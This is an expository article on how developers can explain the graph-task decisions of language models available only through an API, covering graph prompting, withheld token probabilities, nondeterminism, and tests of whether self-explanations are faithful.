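# Explaining the decisions of API-only language models on graph tasks

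## Graphs as prompts, and what an API withholds

Users can query an API-only language model but cannot see its weights, gradients or internal activations. Their software sends text to the model and gets text back through an application programming interface (API). Many of the strongest language models are available only this way. People use them for tasks whose data form a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). For example, a model may sort the papers in a citation network into fields or recommend a product based on past purchases.

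People affected by such an output may ask what produced it. A developer without access to the weights has two main ways to answer. One is to ask the model for its reasons, which it gives as a self-explanation. The other is to change the input, for instance by deleting an edge, and see whether the output changes. An explanation computed this way after the decision is called a post-hoc explanation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings, from local explainability, which deals with individual predictions. An API allows only local explanations. Neither self-explanations nor post-hoc explanations expose the model's computation, so the main question about both is whether they match what drove the output.

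### Four tasks on one small graph

An invented library holds five papers. P1, "Transformers for reading chest X-rays", cites P2, "Detecting tumours in medical images"; P3, "Classifying images from few examples"; and P4, "Training attention models on small datasets". P5, "A survey of automated radiology", cites P2. A librarian has filed P2 and P3 under Computer Vision and P4 under Machine Learning. P1 and P5 have no category yet.

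The library is a text-attributed graph because every node has text, here a title and an abstract. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) define such a graph as a set of nodes *V*, an adjacency matrix *A* with a row and a column for each node, and a text *s<sub>i</sub>* for each node *v<sub>i</sub>*. For the library, *A* is a five-by-five table with a 1 wherever the paper in the row cites the paper in the column. It has four 1s and twenty-one 0s.

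Node classification means predicting a node's category from its own data, its neighbours and the known labels. The labelled nodes form the set *L*, and the nodes to be classified are the rest, *U* = *V* \ *L*. In the library, *L* is {P2, P3, P4} and *U* is {P1, P5}. The task is the same in the benchmark dataset ogbn-arxiv, where the nodes are computer-science papers and there are 40 categories, such as "cs.cv" for computer vision.

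Link prediction means predicting whether two nodes are or will be connected. P5 and P1 both cite P2 and both concern radiology, so a model might predict that a revised version of the survey will cite P1. Recommending an item to a user is also link prediction. If the library adds its readers as nodes, with an edge to each paper a reader has saved, recommending P1 to someone who saved P2 and P3 amounts to predicting a missing edge between that reader and P1.

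A knowledge graph stores each fact as two entities joined by a named relation, such as (P1, *written by*, Ana Ruiz) or (Ana Ruiz, *works at*, Northern University). To answer "Where does the author of P1 work?", a model has to combine these two facts. An explanation of the answer would normally name the facts the model used.

### From graph to prompt

The usual tool for such data is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that learns to predict from a graph by passing information between neighbouring nodes. It takes the matrix *A* directly as input. Each node *i* starts with a list of numbers *h<sub>i</sub>* that represents its text, and each layer *l* of the network updates that list:

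$$h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPD}^{l}\left(h_i^{l-1},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\ \mathrm{MSG}^{l}\left(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}\right)\right)$$

MSG computes a message from each neighbour *j*, AGG combines the messages, for instance by adding them up, and UPD merges the result with the node's existing numbers. After two layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within two edges of it.

A language model behind an API accepts text, so someone has to write the graph out in words. Chen and colleagues first tried to write out all of Cora, a standard citation dataset, with entries such as "node 1: (paper content)" for the text and "node 1 cites node 2" for the edges. This exceeded the input limits of the time, so they used the ego-graph instead: the target node and the nodes around it, here up to two edges away. They listed neighbours with their text and, where the training data supplied them,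 their labels. The model then summarised a sample of these neighbours, about five at a time, and the summary went into the final prompt.

For P1, a prompt that covers only the direct neighbours could look like this:

> Assign the target paper to one category: Computer Vision, Machine Learning or Robotics. Answer with the category name only.
>
> Target paper P1. Title: Transformers for reading chest X-rays. Abstract: (text)
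>
> P1 cites P2. Title: Detecting tumours in medical images. Category: Computer Vision.
>
> P1 cites P3. Title: Classifying images from few examples. Category: Computer Vision.
>
> P1 cites P4. Title: Training attention models on small datasets. Category: Machine Learning.

The model could have based the answer "Computer Vision" on P1's abstract, the titles of the papers it cites, or the matching labels of two of its three neighbours. The answer would be the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell which information the model relied on.

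Input limits are much larger than they were in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model accepts up to 922,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request. A library of 2,500 papers at 250 tokens each would fit, at 625,000 tokens, but the input alone would cost about $12.50 per question at OpenAI's listed prices. Sending only a neighbourhood is therefore cheaper, but whoever picks the neighbourhood also determines which papers can influence the answer. For example, P5 is not in the prompt above, so it cannot have influenced the answer.

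The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. On ogbn-arxiv, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of naming the categories with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of that period, without including any neighbours in the prompt. Accuracy was 48.5% with identifiers of the form "arxiv cs.CV", 51.8% with plain descriptions such as "computer vision", and 74.5% when the prompt referred only to "arxiv cs subcategory". These figures are dated, but they show a continuing difficulty for explanation, since an answer may depend partly on phrasing, which is in neither the nodes nor the edges. The developer's own software can also change the answer after the model returns it. When GPT-3.5 returned a category that was not on the list, Chen and colleagues substituted the listed name with the closest spelling. In such cases the final decision depended partly on a spelling rule that the model had no information about.

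### What comes back through the API

Providers of closed models withhold most of what a researcher would want to examine, including the model's weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers fixed by training. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes from a particular input. Gradients measure how quickly an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

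The three largest American providers differ somewhat on other points. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which was written around the earlier GPT-5.5. It also draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Google's release notes for the Gemini API. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is.

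| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Summary on request; no raw trace | Summary by a different model, off by default on newer models; no raw trace | Summary on request; no raw trace |
| Token probabilities | Only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow | None in the example responses | None from Gemini 3 models |
| Repeatability | No temperature setting while the model reasons | Amount of reasoning varies with the request | Temperature setting deprecated in July 2026; fixed seed is "best effort" |
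| Version pinning | Dated names for many older models; only an undated name for GPT-6 Astra | Undated names such as claude-opus-5-5 | "Stable" names, some of which now lead to newer models |

The loss of token probabilities causes the most difficulty for anyone who wants to measure influence. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. If an API returns these probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"), a developer can see whether "Computer Vision" was much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly. Some earlier models offered logprobs, but access has since shrunk. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether their absence was a bug. The reply was that it was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread,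 *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests that had worked until that day now produced an error. An explanation method that depends on logprobs can therefore stop working suddenly.

Asking the model how confident it is does not make up for what the API withholds. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and nearly always got the maximum value of 1. Newer models may well give more varied figures, but a stated confidence is still a self-explanation and needs checking like any other.

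Evidence is mixed on how far a model's reasoning trace can be trusted to explain its answer. Customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs can read at most a summary of the trace, which they cannot check against the original. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. On several recent Claude models, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, under a category Anthropic calls "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI and Google return the original reasoning only in encrypted form, so that a later request can use it.

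### Why the usual explainers do not carry over

Researchers developed many explanation methods for neural networks before API-only models became common, and many of these methods use gradients. Let *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) be the score that a model gives to category *c*, and let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the list of numbers that represents the *i*-th token of the input. The gradient ∂*f<sub>c</sub>*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* shows how much the score would move if *x<sub>i</sub>* changed a little, and a large value marks the token as influential. The result is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Computing it requires the network's weights and activations, because the calculation works backwards from the score through every layer. It also requires treating the input as numbers that can change by small amounts, whereas an API accepts only whole tokens.

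Explainers for GNNs run into the same wall, sometimes at more than one point. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the small part of a graph that is enough to preserve a prediction. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the messages along the edge by that weight, and tunes the weights by gradient descent. In simplified form, it minimises

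$$-\log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\right) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

where *ŷ* is the original prediction, *X* holds the node data, *σ*(*M*) holds the edge weights and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The first term keeps the prediction in place. The second, whose strength *λ* sets, pushes the weights of unneeded edges towards zero. Through an API, the developer has neither the probability *P* nor its gradient. There is a further obstacle that even full access to token probabilities would not remove: a prompt cannot contain 40% of an edge. The line "P1 cites P2" is either there or not.

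Other explainers don't need gradients. SubgraphX, from Yuan and colleagues in 2021, removes pieces of the graph, runs the GNN again and records how the score for the predicted category changes. It gives each candidate piece a Shapley value, the average change in score when that piece joins different combinations of the others. This method is much closer to what an API permits, since a developer can also delete lines from a prompt. But it needs a numerical score, and the API may return only a category name.

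In the library example, suppose that deleting P2 from the prompt lowers the model's internal probability for "Computer Vision" from 0.93 to 0.71. A method with access to this score would measure a drop of 0.22. A developer who sees only the label would get "Computer Vision" both times and might conclude that P2 made no difference. Deleting P3 alone could give the same misleading result, even if deleting both papers would change the answer. The developer can estimate the probability by repeating the query and calculating the share of runs that return the label, but each estimate takes many calls, while getting the score would take one.

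### When the same question gets a different answer

Repeated queries give varying results because the API normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If the model assigns a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>* to each possible next token *k*, the chance of drawing that token is

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and repeated answers become much more alike. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for that reason. A user of GPT-6 Astra no longer has this option. A fixed seed, which restarts the random draws from the same point, offers only partial help: Google's *Content generation parameters*, in a version from 2025, promises a "best effort" at the same response and adds that "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed."

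Randomness makes even a simple before-and-after test hard to interpret. Suppose the unchanged prompt for P1 returns "Computer Vision" in 70% of runs and "Machine Learning" in 30%. Two identical queries will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a developer who deletes an edge, asks once more and gets a different category has learned very little about the edge. Attribution scores that rest on many such comparisons are also noisy. A self-explanation has a related weakness, since it justifies the answer that happened to come up, and the same prompt might have produced the other answer with equally fluent reasons.

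Explanations can also become outdated more gradually, as providers update their models. Google advises most production applications to use a "stable" model name and says that stable models "usually don't change". It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, but on 8 October it deprecated the model and began automatically sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A deployer who had explained a decision in September could send the same request in November to check the explanation and get an answer from a different model.

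OpenAI's naming of model versions varies by model. It describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Older models have dated names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI lists only the undated gpt-6-astra. It also offers chat-latest, which it re-points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have. A dated name is a better basis for an explanation, but OpenAI announces shutdown dates for models it retires, and after a shutdown nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

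These practices matter most for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, which a developer runs to find out what the model would have answered. The comparison makes sense only if the same model handles both versions. If the developer saves the original answer and runs the changed prompt a month later, a difference could come from the edit, random sampling or a model update. It is safer to run both versions many times on the same day and keep the full prompts, the responses, the model name and the settings.

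### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An example from Chen and colleagues illustrates how the two can differ. They asked GPT-3.5 to classify a medical paper on heart disease and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in men with diabetes. Given only the paper's text, the model answered "Diabetes Mellitus Type 1", which matched the dataset's label. When they added a summary of neighbouring papers, which dealt with type 2 diabetes, the model changed its answer to type 2.

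Chen and colleagues did not ask the model for reasons. Suppose they had, and it had replied, "The study follows adult men with cardiovascular risk factors, a group in which type 2 diabetes is far more common." A doctor might well accept that, since it is medically sensible and refers to the right paper. But the prompt contained the same facts about the same men when the model answered "type 1". Only the neighbour summary changed between the two prompts, and the explanation omits it. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful in the respect that matters most. A faithful one ("the papers around this one are about type 2") would probably impress the doctor much less, since it contains almost nothing about the study itself.

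Comparing the two prompts exposes the gap, which nobody could find by reading the explanation more carefully. A survey that asked doctors to rate explanations would probably favour the wrong one. Evidence that users like or trust an explanation is therefore evidence only that it is plausible.

### Owing an explanation of a model one cannot inspect

A company or public body that builds a service on an API-only model has to answer for decisions without being able to examine how the model reached them. It knows only the data it sent, the wording of its prompt and the rules it applied to the response. In the European Union, the law can require it to explain such decisions. Case C-203/22 arose when a mobile-phone operator turned down a customer after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation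 of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The Court held that a complex formula or an algorithm does not suffice as an explanation, but that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, a court or supervisory authority must weigh the competing interests.

The ruling covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which excludes a misclassified paper but could easily include a lender's use of a model on its applicants' transaction networks. The lender would find it hard to satisfy the words "actually applied" with an unchecked self-explanation from the model, however well it reads. The Court's suggestion about different data is more practical because it describes a counterfactual, which a customer can test through an API without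 access to the model's weights. The lender would still have to run enough queries to distinguish a real effect from a random one, and finish them before the provider replaced the model.

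## Asking the model for its reasons

The simplest way to get an explanation through an API is to ask for one in the prompt. Graph researchers started doing this early, but at first they used the reasons to try to make predictions more accurate.

### TAPE: explanations as input to another model

*Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPE (title, abstract, prediction and explanation), which is designed for models that accept and return only text. TAPE classifies the nodes of a text-attributed graph in three steps.

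The developer first sends GPT-3.5 one prompt per node. For a paper in ogbn-arxiv, the prompt contains the title and abstract, and the developer asks for five likely categories, ordered from most to least likely, and the model's reasoning. For a paper about a dataset of curved text in photographs, GPT-3.5 put computer vision first because the dataset concerns text detection in scenes, and it justified artificial intelligence by pointing to "deep learning techniques such as DeconvNet". For PubMed, a collection of papers on diabetes, the developer also asks for quotes from the text to support each choice. The prompts contain no neighbours, so GPT-3.5 has no citations to base its answer on.

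He and colleagues then used a smaller language model, DeBERTa, which they could train on four graphics cards, to turn this text into numbers. They trained one copy on the original titles and abstracts and another on the explanations, both to predict the known labels. For each node, the first copy produces a list of numbers, *h*<sub>orig</sub>, and the second produces *h*<sub>expl</sub>. The researchers encoded the ranked categories without a language model. Each of the five positions becomes a row of 40 digits, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0s elsewhere, and a simple linear layer compresses the 200 digits into *h*<sub>pred</sub>.

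Finally, three GNNs each take one of these lists along with the citation matrix *A*, and TAPE averages their predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(f_{\text{orig}}(h_{\text{orig}}, A) + f_{\text{expl}}(h_{\text{expl}}, A) + f_{\text{pred}}(h_{\text{pred}}, A)\right)$$

Citations enter the process only at this point, so TAPE's final category can differ from GPT-3.5's first choice. GPT-3.5's text does not explain the final category, because a different model chooses it. A developer who showed users that text as the reason for the final category would be misleading them.

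The results are now mainly of historical interest. In a preliminary study, GPT-3.5 alone classified 73.5% of ogbn-arxiv papers correctly. RevGAT, a GNN, reached 70.8% using the dataset's standard word features, and the best published result at the time was 76.6%. TAPE reached 77.5% with RevGAT as its GNN. Because GPT-3.5 might have seen some of the papers in training, He and colleagues also collected 46,198 papers from 2023, after its training data ended. GPT-3.5 scored 73.6% on those, which suggests that it was not mainly recalling individual papers.

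He and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. RevGAT reached 75.0% accuracy with the original text alone, 75.3% with the explanations alone and 75.2% with the ranked categories alone. The explanations also helped the full system, but how much depended on the GNN. Removing only the explanations lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9% with RevGAT. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with GraphSAGE, another GNN, and by 0.1 points with a third, GCN.

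### Why useful explanations need not be faithful

The gain in accuracy shows that the explanations help a GNN predict labels, but not that they correctly report what led GPT-3.5 to its answers. An explanation can also help by adding background knowledge, condensing a long abstract or repeating the model's guess. In one PubMed case, the explanation linked certain strains of mice to type 2 diabetes, which the abstract at most implied. A GNN trained on the explanations classified the paper correctly, while one trained on the original text did not. That link would have helped the GNN just as much if GPT-3.5 had chosen its answer for some other reason.

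He and colleagues offer a theorem about when explanations help, and it has the same limitation. Let *E* be the explanation, *Z<sub>L</sub>* the large model's internal representation of the text, *Z* the smaller model's representation and *y* the correct label. The conditional entropy *H*(*y* | *Z*) measures how uncertain *y* remains for someone who knows *Z*. The theorem assumes "fidelity", meaning that *E* preserves nearly all the information in *Z<sub>L</sub>*, so that *H*(*Z<sub>L</sub>* | *E*) is a small number *ε*. It also assumes that *Z<sub>L</sub>* would reduce the uncertainty about *y* by some larger amount *ε′*. It follows that

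$$H(y \mid Z, E) \le H(y \mid Z, Z_L) + H(Z_L \mid E) = H(y \mid Z) - \varepsilon' + \varepsilon < H(y \mid Z)$$

Fidelity therefore implies usefulness under these assumptions, but the experiments measured only usefulness, which does not imply fidelity. Fidelity in this sense also differs from faithfulness, because a text could preserve almost everything in *Z<sub>L</sub>* and still state the wrong cause for the answer.

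Later experiments by Chen and colleagues show that explanations can help for other reasons. They had GPT-3.5 list and describe the technical terms in each paper, without choosing a category or justifying anything. On Cora, with 20 labelled papers per category, a GCN reached 82.6% accuracy on the original text, 83.4% with TAPE's explanations added and 84.6% with the term descriptions added instead. On PubMed the explanations did better, at 87.4% against 82.9% for the term descriptions. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the explanations still contained GPT-3.5's predictions, which were much more accurate on PubMed than on Cora.

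The benefit also depended on which model converted the explanations into numbers. With a fine-tuned DeBERTa, adding the explanations raised accuracy on Cora from 59.2% to 78.0%. With e5-large, a stronger text encoder, the gain was less than one percentage point. Changing the encoder does not change how faithful the explanations are to GPT-3.5, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of faithfulness.

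He and colleagues found something similar when they replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 2, an open model that classified only 44.2% of ogbn-arxiv papers correctly by itself. More than half of Llama 2's explanations therefore accompanied a wrong first choice, yet TAPE still reached 76.2% accuracy, only 1.3 points lower than with GPT-3.5. This was partly because TAPE also had the original text.

### Four ways to ask

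A developer who wants explanations for their own sake has to decide what to ask for. One choice is whether the answer or the reasons should come first. The order matters because each token depends on those already written. For a prompt *x*, an answer *a* and reasons *r*, the probability of a whole reply is

$$P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a) \quad \text{(answer first)} \qquad\qquad P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r) \quad \text{(reasons first)}$$

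If the model writes its answer, such as "Computer Vision", before its reasons, the reasons cannot have influenced the answer, although they may still correctly describe what did. If the reasons come first, they can influence the answer, but the model may also write them and then choose on other grounds. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the written text, which is possible only when the text precedes the answer. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model decided, which is possible in either order.

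A developer can test reasons given after the answer by changing the parts of the input they mention. If the reasons come before the answer, the developer can also change the reasoning itself, put the altered version in the prompt and ask for a category. If the category stays the same whatever the reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on it. The distinction is less clear for models that always reason before replying, such as GPT-6 Astra. When asked for the answer first, such a model produces hidden reasoning, then the answer, then a visible justification.

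A developer can also ask for a score for each part of the input, for example from 0 to 100 for each cited paper. The model writes these scores as text, so they need not match any measured effect on the output, even though they look like an attribution. The scores do imply an order. If P2 gets 40 and P4 gets 5, deleting P2 should change the answer more often than deleting P4. The sizes of the scores are testable only if the prompt defines a unit, such as the expected drop, in percentage points, in how often the model returns the same category when that paper is removed.

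The remaining option is to ask for a counterfactual that would flip the answer, such as "Without P2 and P3, I would have chosen Machine Learning." This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and the developer can test it by deleting the two papers and running the prompt again. The prompt should ask for the smallest change and say which changes count. Otherwise the model can offer something safe but uninformative, such as replacing the whole abstract with one about robots. Even if the prediction is correct, a smaller change might have been enough. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares self-explanations with post-hoc methods on the related task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing.

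A model's written reasons are harder to test than a counterfactual, but they can also help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers to altered questions better when they could read its explanations, although some explanations were badly misleading.

### Asking can change the answer

A request for reasons is part of the prompt, so it can affect the decision being explained. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give this as one reason to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. They cite earlier studies in which asking for explanations lowered accuracy, and note that removing a single comma from the input can change a prediction.

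The evidence from graph tasks is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on five datasets with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 64.0% on Cora and from 90.8% to 86.3% on PubMed, but raised it slightly on two other datasets. When the prompt also contained solved examples, accuracy fell on four datasets and stayed the same on the fifth. Each figure averages only two samples of 200 nodes, and accuracy often differed more between the samples than with and without the instruction. He and colleagues found that a similar instruction raised accuracy on ogbn-arxiv by one point, from 69.5% to 70.5%. Moving the paper's title from after the abstract to before it had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 72.0% to 69.5%.

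Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and asking for reasons turns 20 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy stays the same, but a fifth of the answers have changed. These changes matter more for explanation than the average does, because a user wants to understand a particular decision.

Classification is especially open to such changes because several categories are often defensible. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Cora paper, labeled Reinforcement Learning, about a neural network that controls a house's heating. Thinking step by step, GPT-3.5 wrote that the paper uses "neural network reinforcement learning and prediction techniques" and concluded that the category must be Neural Networks, although the same observation would have supported the official label equally well.

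Writing the reasons first also makes the final choice look more certain. Siegel and colleagues compared both orders on language tasks, using models whose token probabilities they could read, and found that answers tended to have higher confidence after an explanation. Suppose, as before, that the model returns "Computer Vision" for P1 in 70% of runs when it gives only a category. With reasons first, it might begin 70% of its replies by discussing X-ray images and 30% by discussing transformers, and then almost always choose the category that fits that discussion. Each reply would look certain, but the model would still choose "Computer Vision" in only about 70% of runs.

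One remedy is to split the task into two requests. The developer first asks for the category alone and saves it, then sends the original prompt again with the saved category and asks for reasons. The request for reasons can no longer affect the decision, but the explanation now comes from a separate run, which has no record of the computation that produced the answer. A developer can test for this weakness by supplying a category that the model did not choose. If the model gives equally fluent reasons for that category, their fluency is weak evidence of why it made the original choice.

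### Explaining predicted links

Huang, Parviz and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Good Temporal Graph Learners?*, used a version of this approach for link prediction, asking for an explanation after the answer. Their framework, TGTalker, handles temporal graphs, in which every edge has a time. In one dataset an edge means that someone edited a Wikipedia page, and in another that a student sent someone a message. Nodes appear only as numbers, so the model has no text about them. The prompt lists the 300 most recent edges, five solved examples and the latest two interactions of one node. The model then predicts which node it will contact next.

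To sort the explanations, Huang and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, write samples and propose categories. Human annotators then helped settle on ten, including "Most Recent Interaction", "Most Frequent Past Destination", "Sequence or Alternation Logic" and "Lack of Data". The model that made each prediction also categorised its own explanation. Huang and colleagues analysed the first 5,000 test predictions on the Wikipedia and student datasets for GPT-4.1-mini, the only API-only model in the study, and for the open model Llama3-8B.

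TGTalker used the same model for the sorting on the grounds that only the predicting model has access to the reasoning behind its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it made the prediction. TGTalker's own definition of the task also allows a different model to write the explanation.

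One published explanation shows how unreliable the sorting can be. GPT-4.1-mini listed the past contacts of node 431 as 2461, 3662, 3662, 2461 and 3662. It described this as alternation, predicted 3662 again because that node appeared slightly more often, and put the explanation under "Sequence or Alternation Logic". But the list does not strictly alternate, and if it did, the next contact would be 2461. The prediction is supported by the frequency argument, which has its own category.

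Other explanations were useful because they pointed to a possible error in the prompts. For several different nodes, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations included a remark that the "past interactions" in the prompt belonged to node 1546, which suggests that the software had inserted the wrong node's history. A developer can check such a remark by reading the prompt, without knowing how the model reached its prediction.

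Huang and colleagues compared the explanations only with the models' accuracy in each category. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly when it cited a lack of data and well when it cited recent or frequent contacts. Llama3-8B did surprisingly well even when it cited a lack of data. GPT-4.1-mini's pattern is reassuring, but it does not show that the model used recency or frequency. Nodes that keep contacting the same partner are easy to predict by almost any method, and their repeated contacts are easy to cite in an explanation. A simple rule that predicts repeats of recently seen edges outperformed GPT-4.1-mini on both datasets.

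A direct test would take the predictions that the model attributed to the most recent interaction, delete that interaction from each prompt and check whether the prediction changed. When Huang and colleagues removed all the recent interactions for Qwen3-8B, its score on the Wikipedia data fell from 0.649 to 0.322, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the interactions mattered on average, but the experiment did not test individual explanations. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train link forecasters to write out their reasoning, as in *Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs* (2025).

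### A prompt and a reply for the library

The library's developer could ask about P1 in several ways at once:

> Assign the target paper to one category: Computer Vision, Machine Learning or Robotics. Target paper P1: Transformers for reading chest X-rays. Abstract: (text). P1 cites P2, Detecting tumours in medical images (Computer Vision); P3, Classifying images from few examples (Computer Vision); and P4, Training attention models on small datasets (Machine Learning). Give the category first, then your reasons. Score P1's own text and each cited paper from 0 to 100 for its influence on your choice. Then name the smallest set of cited papers whose removal would change the category.

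An invented reply, with letters added to mark its claims, might be:

> The category is Computer Vision. (a) The paper analyses chest X-rays, which are images. (b) Two of the three papers it cites are in Computer Vision. (c) I relied mainly on the title and abstract, and the citations only confirmed my choice. (d) I score P1's text 70, P2 20, P3 5 and P4 5. (e) Removing P2 and P3 would change the category to Machine Learning. (f) I considered Robotics but ruled it out.

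| Claim | Can the developer test it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| (a) X-rays are images | Only as a fact about the paper | Read the abstract |
| (b) Two of three citations match | Only as a fact about the prompt | Count the labels |
| (c) The text mattered most | Yes | Remove P1's title and abstract, then restore them and remove the citations; compare how often the category changes |
| (d) Influence scores | The order, but not the sizes | Remove each item in turn and rank the effects |
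| (e) Removing P2 and P3 changes the category | Yes | Remove both and repeat the query many times |
| (f) Robotics was considered | No | The API returns no full record of rejected options |

Claims (a) and (b) are true, but the model may have used neither. A user who checks only those two could easily trust the rest. Claims (c) and (e) are hard to reconcile, since removing citations that only confirmed the choice should not change it. Suppose the model returns "Computer Vision" in 90 of 100 runs with the full prompt. If it still does so in 87 of 100 runs without P2 and P3, claim (e) is wrong. If the number falls to 30, the result supports claim (e) and casts doubt on claim (c).

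With a real paper, the model might also recognise the title from its training and recall the category. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can answer from such knowledge even when the input lacks the necessary information. The model might then give the same category without the abstract and the citations, and a reply that gave either as the reason would be unfaithful.

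## Which parts of a graph the models rely on

According to the invented reply about P1, the paper's own text mattered most and the citations only confirmed the choice. Experiments on whole datasets show how often claims like this are likely to be true. Researchers remove or alter one kind of input for every node, for instance by deleting all the edges, and measure how far accuracy falls. If it falls a lot, many answers depended on that input, and truthful explanations of them would usually have to mention it. Explaining a single answer takes a separate test, because a model could rely on citations for most papers and on the abstract for P1.

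### Text, edges and labels

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts*, Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of connecting a language model to a graph. Prompting puts the target node and its neighbours into a single prompt, as in the library example. In tool use, the model requests one thing at a time, such as a node's text, label or list of neighbours, until it is ready to answer. In code generation, which they call Graph-as-Code, the software stores the graph as a table with a row for each node and columns for its text, neighbours and label. The model writes a short command to query the table, reads the output, and writes another command or answers. Their main model was o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

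The Cora and Cornell datasets differ in text length and in homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a category. The model saw only the titles of Cora's papers, whereas Cornell's nodes are university web pages with much longer text.

| | Cora | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 82.5% | 11.6% |
| Accuracy of label propagation, which reads no text | 76.6% | 41.7% |
| Prompting, no neighbours | 64.2% | 81.6% |
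| Prompting, neighbours one hop away | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Prompting, neighbours up to two hops away | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| Tool use, basic version | 74.0% | 91.3% |
| Graph-as-Code | 85.2% | 92.7% |

On Cora, the direct neighbours raised accuracy by almost 18 points, and the second hop added only 1.5. On Cornell, the direct neighbours added nothing. Label propagation gives an idea of how much the edges and known labels reveal by themselves. It computes

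$$\hat{Y} = (D^{-1}A)^{10}\,Y$$

where *Y* has a row for each node with a 1 under its known label, and *D* holds the number of neighbours of each node. Each multiplication replaces a node's row with the average of its neighbours' rows. This simple rule beats o4-mini's reading of the titles on Cora, but on Cornell it does no better than always guessing the commonest category.

The researchers then deleted edges and labels at random and cut each node's text to a fixed percentage of its length. Accuracy fell mainly as edges were removed on Cora and ogbn-arxiv, but mainly as text was removed on Cornell. A truthful explanation would therefore usually need to mention the neighbours for a Cora paper and the page's own words for a Cornell page, even though the model and the prompt format are the same. A developer who wants to know what explanations should mention has to repeat the test on their own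 data.

Including neighbours in the prompt can help even when homophily is low. In Texas, another set of university pages, homophily is only 6.7%, yet adding direct neighbours raised accuracy from 53.2% to 71.4%. A neighbour in a different category can be informative, for example if student pages tend to link to course pages.

The effect of deleting labels is less clear. Finkelshtein and colleagues report that prompting got rapidly worse on Cora, ogbn-arxiv and Cornell as they deleted either edges or labels. The Cornell result is hard to reconcile with their other results, because a two-hop prompt that has lost all its edges contains no neighbours, and prompts without neighbours scored only 2.6 points lower on that dataset.

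Deletion can also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to content. On a dataset of photography products, two-hop prompts hit o4-mini's 200,000-token input limit, so cutting the text could improve accuracy by making the prompts fit. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the product descriptions were misleading the model.

### Why generated code withstands deleted edges

Deleting edges hardly affected Graph-as-Code as long as either the text or the labels remained. When a prompt lists only a node's neighbours, deleting the edges also removes those neighbours' text and labels, but a program can still read every row of the table. For P1, it could search the titles for "images" and look up the labels of matching papers. Edges became important to Graph-as-Code only when the researchers had also cut the text.

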